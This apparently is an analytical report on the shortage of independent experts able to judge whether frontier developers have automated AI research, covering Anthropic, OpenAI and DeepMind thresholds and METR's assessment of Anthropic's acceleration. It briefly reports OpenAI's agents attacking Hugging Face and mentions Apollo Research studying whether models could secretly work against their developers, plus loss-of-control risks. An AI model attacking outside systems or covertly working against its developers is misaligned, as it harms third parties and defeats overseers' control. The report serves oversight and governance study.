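# The shortage of independent experts able to judge AI research automation

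## Who decides today whether AI research has been automated

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do or speed up the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. After an expert workshop in July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defined it broadly as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. By that definition, the leading companies have already begun automating their research. The dispute is over how far they have got and what a company should do once it has got far enough.

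Training a large model takes a great deal of computing time, so engineers look for ways to make the training program reach the same result faster. They code an idea, test it in a small trial, and keep or drop the change based on the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given this kind of task to both its models and its staff under a fixed time budget, and the models now do significantly better, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. IFP divides the work into software engineering, which means writing the code that runs the experiments, and research taste, which means choosing the experiments worth running. It finds the evidence of progress in taste less clear. The distinction matters because a model that picks the experiments as well as writing the code leaves the researcher with little to do except watch.

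IFP sees three dangers if the automation of AI research goes far. Hazardous capabilities in hacking or biology could arrive before anyone has built defences against them. People could lose control of systems that improve faster than the tools for monitoring them. A leading company could also keep for its own use models far ahead of anything the public has, and gain economic or political power from them. IFP concedes, however, that full automation might only maintain the present pace of progress. Measurements of whether progress is speeding up conflict, so it matters who judges them. Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new and steeper trend line, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had as of August 2026 seen no recent speed-up in the field as a whole.

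Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have tried to set thresholds for research automation in advance. A threshold is a level of automation at which a developer's policy or a law calls for extra safeguards or other action. A finding is the formal judgement that a threshold has or has not been crossed. A developer has more reason to want a finding of "not crossed", because a finding of "crossed" means spending money or losing time.

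### The thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is substitution, where Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

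Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed therefore brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

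This wording changed during 2026. The February version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took that to mean doubled productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified in its change log that it meant doubled progress. By July the fixed years were gone. Progress must now be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Readers could at least try to look up the February baseline, but to apply the July version they have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. If progress had already sped up for other reasons, such as more chips, the bar is higher than before.

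In August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, its periodic assessment of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic merges, and that this has made research there significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also reports that the clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains. Anthropic's finding therefore relies on an estimate of speed. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

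Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons as well as its research threshold. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" a threat actor, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's models may give threat actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording reflects the danger better, which may well be true, but it is awkward that the company deciding whether a threshold has been met can also change it.

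Anthropic's policy does not automatically require it to stop development if it finds that a model has crossed the AI research threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has instead listed what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions, including pursuing ambitious security research projects, keeping logs of all critical development work and having AI systems search them for signs of trouble, and systematically checking how Claude behaves. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a model over the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes that it holds a significant lead. It argues that if one careful company stopped alone,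 the least careful ones would set the pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High", which requires stronger security controls, when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI accepts either an early or a late sign of it. The early sign is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is that generational improvements, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, take about four weeks, a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

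OpenAI's late sign amounts to progress running five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's factor is two, but against a different baseline, so the two can't simply be ranked. Three months at five times the speed is fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, all of which would happen before the sign was confirmed. Timely detection therefore depends mostly on the early sign, but the forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains that OpenAI never supplies a criterion for "superhuman".

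OpenAI's consequence is harsher on paper. At Critical, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI also writes that standard, so it decides when the halt ends. The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising it after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

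Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so if no safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 (September 2025) grouped the levels into three families, covering misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend). Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) merges the research and misalignment families. When it released the framework's second version, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for models that reach a research level.

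### Who makes the finding

The company does, in all three cases.

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the "ultimate determination" under the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees set up to keep the company to its mission, are told of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case rests largely on the claim that its models add little to a risk other developers already pose.

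Anthropic is required to complete an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has already judged to be over the research threshold and the published version omits so much that a reader could not properly assess the conclusions. A finding that a model has not crossed the threshold therefore requires no review, although it is the finding an outsider would most want to check. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review regardless, but it had not done so when The Next Web covered the August report.

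Anthropic does invite reviewers without being obliged to. The main example is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests models and reviews developers' claims. METR (2026) published its review of the automated-research part of the February Risk Report in May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) lists the material its staff had: a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much more than the public gets. The main case in the next section is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

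At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders reviews the evidence first. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testing takes place if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it, and "when available and feasible".

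The hacking threshold in the same framework shows how this works in practice. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who thought that if the attack fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold works. He had no means of settling the question himself. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a newer model, Astra, and on 1 September it declared the threshold met in *Path to Astra*. This shows that a developer will sometimes reach a conclusion that is inconvenient for it, which should count in OpenAI's favour, although OpenAI still chose the evidence and the date.

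Google DeepMind has published less about its procedure. It commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The United States and the United Kingdom have government testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They work by agreement with the developers and so far have mainly tested capabilities other than automating AI research. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, CAISI helped test GPT-5.5 on biology and both institutes helped test it on hacking, while self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. The post proposes that independent bodies make the determination instead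 of the laboratories.

The newest promise of outside scrutiny came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump presented a White House accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the accord signalled no government regulation for now and set out voluntary steps for the companies. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An auditor of safety practices might never be asked whether a research threshold has been crossed. NPR also found that no law yet required outside evaluation. A later section covers the audit laws that states and Congress have taken up, along with the rules on disclosure and recusal.

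At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds. Its *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. It acknowledges that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment" but does not say who would judge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

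### Two senses of independence

Nearly all of these documents use the word "independent", which covers two different things. One is freedom from influence, meaning that nobody with an interest in the answer can steer the judgement by choosing what the judge sees, editing what the judge publishes, or deciding whether the judge is invited back. The other is absence of ties, meaning that the judge has no shares, salary, family link or past job that would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt the result. A judge can have one without the other. A former employee who still holds stock may reach an honest verdict against her financial interest, but few people will believe it. A professor with no connection to any developer may work from a summary that the company wrote and be steered without noticing.

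Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers cover both freedom from influence and absence of ties, and they are fairly strict for a voluntary policy. Reviewers should have incentives to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation may hold no financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and everyone above them in the reporting line, may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also requires significant expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. It admits that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review.

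Requiring expertise makes the other requirements hard to meet. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with this expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. The next two sections therefore deal with competence, covering what a judge has to know and see and how many people qualify. The sections on equity, pay and personal links, on moves between employers, and on disclosure, recusal and divestment deal with whether judges have ties to the companies. Those on evaluators' dependence on the companies, and on clearances and confidentiality agreements, deal with whether judges are free from influence. Together, these sections examine whether a panel can be found whose members understand the evidence and have no stake in the answer.

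## What a judge has to know and see

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon limit the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best worked example of what judging a research threshold involves.

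They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the team, but not all, took this view. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, so the range runs from well below the threshold to well above it.

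METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks. It also supplied records of how efficiently it trains models and how much computing power training takes, headcounts, code counts, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning.

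### Benchmark scores of unreleased models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading them. A single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines many into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, for its released and unreleased models. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

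Estimates of the acceleration depend on whether they include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The technical document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A statistician working only from public scores could make no mistakes and still underestimate the acceleration. METR could also place the unreleased models on a timeline, because it knew when each one became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

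The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. An index also has to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, and the assumption about how difficulty is spread along that scale matters even more. When a model goes from solving 90% of the tasks to 95%, its score may rise a little or a lot, depending on how hard the last few tasks are assumed to be. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Good statistics can establish that range but can't narrow it much.

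The estimate also depends on which models are compared. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how several companies train their models, and hardly anyone does.

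After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic's speed-up was the same one OpenAI had a year earlier, and is being wrongly attributed to AI coding agents.

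This objection is serious, and the benchmark data can't refute it. METR thought the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and nobody attributed that to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. So the disagreement is about why the faster pace has continued, and most of METR's evidence on that is redacted.

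A judge also has to know what the scores measure. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier Mythos Preview model, suggests that Anthropic may optimise harder for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent tests. METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes less than others would push the estimate the other way. Models are also nearing the top scores on the benchmarks, which leaves little room to show improvement. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on messier work, although METR notes that index growth has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

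### Computing power and training methods

A company can get better models by spending more on training, so the most obvious alternative explanation for the new trend is that Anthropic began to increase its training compute faster than before. In that case, AI assistance might have had nothing to do with the trend. METR's firmest conclusion concerns this possibility. It looked at compute figures for each part of training and was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

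One large model can mislead a judge who has only a few data points. Forecasting AI Futures cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger tier called Capybara. If its training compute was above Anthropic's usual trend, the jump in scores might be temporary, and progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. Total compute can also grow at its old rate while the company shifts it to a more effective kind of training, which is roughly what nostalgebraist suspects. METR had the compute breakdown needed to investigate this, but its readers do not.

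Algorithmic efficiency is harder to judge than compute. It measures how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same result. METR saw Anthropic's records of these gains in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning. It also saw records of how fully the company used its chips. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress from the published version, although they probably measure research output better than benchmark scores do.

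Algorithmic gains are easy to misread. A method that saves half the compute in a small trial may save nothing in a full-sized run, and two methods that each save a third may overlap and together save much less than the sum. Engineers who have recently trained a large model learn which trial results tend to hold at full size. An academic who trains small models knows the problem exists but has little basis for judging its size in a particular case.

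METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Staff, code and interviews

Anthropic has been hiring. If it merely added people faster than before, an analyst who ignored this would credit the new researchers' work to AI. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. METR had headcounts and some information on which staff had produced which advances. But headcount is a poor measure of research effort, because a few people may account for most of the important ideas and a new hire may take months to become useful. An economist would know how to adjust for this but would need someone inside the company to say whose work had mattered.

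Counts of code are less reliable than they look. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since the count ignores quality. Thomas Kwa of METR nonetheless used several standard economic models to estimate what the figure implied, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before (Kwa 2026). In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done.

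Readers of Kwa's note asked about bottlenecks. If half of a researcher's time used to go on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code, because the other work would then fill all of the researcher's time. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that either the other work is less of a bottleneck than this assumes, or much of the extra code is less useful than the old code was. Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed with him and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

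Interviews can show how AI changes research, which counts and graphs of scores can't. According to Brinsa, one researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments because coding up a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI they now tested many more. But 15 conversations can't replace a survey of the company, and METR had agreed their scope beforehand and left out particularly sensitive topics. People also tend to explain changes in terms of their own work, so a researcher whose coding has sped up may talk about coding and a manager who has been recruiting may talk about recruitment.

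An interviewer has to know enough to ask good follow-up questions. If a researcher says that an AI system "found" an improvement, a judge needs to ask who proposed the idea, how many attempts failed before it, and whether the improvement went into a real training run. Staff told METR that AI was helping people do research more than it was making contributions of its own, though they also reported "signs of life" of autonomous work in some parts of model training. Bot Mutiny adds METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts fully on its own. An interviewer would have to know which parts those were to reach that conclusion.

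### What a twelvefold gain amounts to

Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average in October was about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not carry over directly to the whole company.

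In an earlier survey about AI use, METR (2026) warned that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, and it asked about speed separately from the value of what people produced. A large gain in speed can come with little gain in value. For example, someone may use AI to make a chart 20 times faster than she could by hand, but if she would never have bothered to make it by hand, the chart may be worth very little.

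"Twelve times faster" may also mean different things to different voters, who are probably thinking of the last few things that went quickly when they click on an emoji. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one where staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring, on everything from coding to meetings. The paper considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely.

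Even if the twelvefold figure is right for the work people do with AI, the effect on the pace of research depends on how long everything else takes. An experiment might take ten days, five to prepare and five waiting for the training run to finish. If preparation becomes 12 times faster, it takes about ten hours (0.42 of a day), but the run still takes five days. The experiment now takes 5.42 days, so it is about 1.8 times faster (10 ÷ 5.42). If preparation took no time, the experiment would be twice as fast, which is the most that speeding up preparation could achieve.

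In general, if a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The result depends far more on *p* than on *s*:

| Share of the time that AI speeds up twelvefold | Overall speed-up | Limit if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.7 times | 10 times |

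The law assumes that people wait idly for the slow part, but researchers can rearrange their work by preparing several experiments while one is running, or by thinking harder about which run should get the computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a more flexible model to work backwards from METR's result and ask how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

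The example in Anthropic's policy, where a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain, illustrates Cotra's first step. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up by about 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

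Her second step concerns how researchers make that progress, which takes both their labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. If experiment compute stays the same, progress then grows with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for easy ideas running out sooner when research moves faster, she arrives at roughly 10 times, which she calls very uncertain. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the Slack polls.

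The same model can also be used to predict progress from labour. Twelve times the labour gives about 3.5 times the algorithmic progress (the square root of 12). Growth in compute, which made up half of the old pace in the policy's example, is unchanged, so the total comes to about 2.2 times the old pace. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a twofold gain for the company.

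The agreement between the figures of 10 and 12 depends on an assumption about the relative weights of labour and compute. If labour counted for one third and compute for two thirds, tripling algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour, and the staff polls would fall far short of that. If labour counted for two thirds, it would take about five times the labour, and the polls would look too high. Nobody outside the companies has good data on these weights, and it's doubtful that anybody inside does. The match between 10 and 12 is therefore only weak evidence for either number.

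### How much of the speed-up to credit to AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. Most of the evidence for this is not public, METR calls the judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

To attribute a speed-up to AI, a judge has to estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers would have written more code by hand, but they would also have chosen their experiments differently and perhaps hired other people. Having some teams work without AI for a few months could help, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to volunteer for that experiment. METR instead ruled out the explanations it could test, such as compute, and used judgement to weigh the rest.

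The 80% does matter for Anthropic's threshold. In METR's benchmark estimate, the pace went from 1 to 1.9. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes supplied the remaining 0.18, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. The company would then be moving almost twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would today without AI. One of the two baselines in Anthropic's policy is the pace the company "would expect" without significant AI contributions. METR's central figures fall short of the threshold if that means today's pace without AI, but almost exactly match it if it means the historical pace.

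The historical pace may also be an unreliable baseline. Infobae reports METR's concern that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But Anthropic's engineers already had coding agents for part of the baseline period, so the baseline may include some help from AI, and the true acceleration may be larger than it appears.

### METR's conclusions beside Anthropic's

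METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's Risk Reports on this subject. In February Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. METR agreed but thought the argument inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

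Much of METR's criticism concerned the staff survey that Anthropic had used to show that its models could not yet replace researchers. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Any competent survey researcher could have found these faults. METR also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then. Recognizing that problem takes more knowledge of how AI research works.

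By August the question was the size of the speed-up, which Anthropic publicly put at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

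METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, while Anthropic concluded from the same figures, including a value of 1.97, that they had not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

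Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On her own reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed it. METR's assessment gives estimates of the pace, but the formal finding is up to Anthropic.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on 5 November in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy. The report would also have to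 settle which baseline counts. Under the policy, McCandlish and the chief executive together determine where the company stands, so his reply carries more weight than an ordinary company response.

### Which of these skills exist outside the companies

Much of METR's work did not require experience training a frontier model. Its strongest criticisms of the February report were about survey methods, and its most important caveats about the 1.9 figure were about statistics. Fewer parts required that experience, but the final judgement depends heavily on them.

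| Evidence | Who outside a frontier developer could judge it | What takes recent frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in benchmark scores | A statistician | Knowing which internal models are comparable |
| Content of the benchmarks | An academic machine-learning researcher | Knowing how far training aimed at the tests |
| Training compute | An academic machine-learning researcher, for the totals | Recognising a change of method behind unchanged totals |
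| Algorithmic efficiency | Very few people | Knowing which gains survive in a full-sized run |
| Headcount and code | An economist | Knowing whose work mattered |
| Staff surveys | A survey researcher | Little |
| Interviews | A skilled interviewer, in part | Knowing what to ask next |
| Share due to AI, and future bottlenecks | An economist, for the model | Supplying realistic numbers for the model |

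A statistician could have told Anthropic that an estimate of 1.97 with a wide interval did not justify writing "not yet". An economist could have insisted that Anthropic state the weight it gave labour relative to compute, because the answer depends on it. Neither would have needed to know how to train a model, but both would have needed the private figures.

METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in the result. If more internal detail could keep changing the minds of full-time specialists, a panel of professors with a summary and a two-day meeting would do worse.

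METR also met often with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Without them METR would have needed much longer, but it also learned how to read the evidence partly from employees of the company it was assessing. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but a judge who had recently trained large models elsewhere would have been better placed to notice an interpretation that was convenient for Anthropic. Such experience probably goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a frontier developer before large-scale reasoning training became standard would have missed the change that nostalgebraist thinks explains the whole trend.

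### Qualified people disagree

Experts with the right skills and full access still disagree. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team disagreed with each other and were uncertain after spending eleven weeks with the same data. METR had not expected a large acceleration beforehand. It reasoned that research gets harder as it goes on and that progress depends on compute, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both follow the subject closely, and if METR's central estimate is right, both expected far too little acceleration.

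They might have been right, though. A speed-up of 1.3 is at the edge of the range METR would find unsurprising, and METR got 1.4 when it included all developers' models. Someone who trusts that wider comparison and gives weight to a late switch to reasoning training can see a modest effect from AI in the public evidence, while someone who trusts the internal models and the staff's accounts will see close to a doubling. Cotra goes further and argues that the acceleration could compound, with each improved model speeding up work on the next.

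Researchers disagreed about this before METR's data. The eight AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 mostly expected AI to take over engineering tasks such as coding and debugging first, but differed on how much this would speed up research. Participants at CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed about where automation would lead, and CSET concluded that their views rested on different assumptions, so new evidence might not bring them together. Someone who expects bottlenecks will see a year of doubled benchmark progress as a temporary gain from easy improvements, while someone who expects compounding will see it as the start of compounding growth. A panel drawn from only one camp could have every qualification in the table and still give a predictable answer.

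## How many qualified people there are and where they work

There seems to be no census of the people who could judge whether a developer has automated its research. The closest substitute is a general statement in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026). Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are outside bodies that governments designate or license to check AI systems against stated criteria. The paper says that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers, citing a 2025 work by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, but it gives no number.

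Any count of qualified people has to start from headcounts that companies, newspapers and nonprofits publish for other reasons. Most of these include salespeople, engineers and administrators as well as researchers, so they give little more than an upper limit.

### Staff at the developers

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The story came from the Financial Times, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and OpenAI did not respond. The new jobs were to be in product development, engineering, research and sales. If a third of the 4,500 employees did research, which is only a guess, OpenAI had about 1,500 researchers in March.

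In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), takes the letter as its starting point. The count includes only people who were willing to sign, and some of them may never have trained a model. Still, with the OpenAI figure, it suggests that the developers together employ at least a couple of thousand people who do AI research.

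Far fewer of these researchers could judge whether AI research automation has reached a threshold. Those who design chips or tune a chatbot's tone have no special insight into how much AI has sped up the whole company. METR believed that two of Anthropic's researchers knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. If a company that size has two leading experts on the subject, the industry may have a few dozen.

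### Staff at the evaluators

METR's website names 25 technical and seven operations staff, and lists its leadership, policy staff and advisors separately. This is compatible with the totals reported in the press. Business Insider put METR's staff at around 35, a figure repeated in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, while CNBC (2026), citing METR's website, gives fewer than 50 full-time staff. The 25 technical staff are the most relevant group here, but even that figure is higher than the number of people able to judge AI research automation, because it includes people who build and run the testing software as well as people who study the results.

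In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools close to what its own risk assessors have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. That is about a quarter of METR's technical staff. Executives of six companies signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A team of six for each company would take 36 people, more than METR's entire technical staff.

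The other evaluators are also busy. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire's staff will analyse what goes on inside the models. Both jobs require rare skills, but neither involves estimating how much AI has sped up research, so the staff of these organisations can't automatically be counted among the experts qualified to make that estimate.

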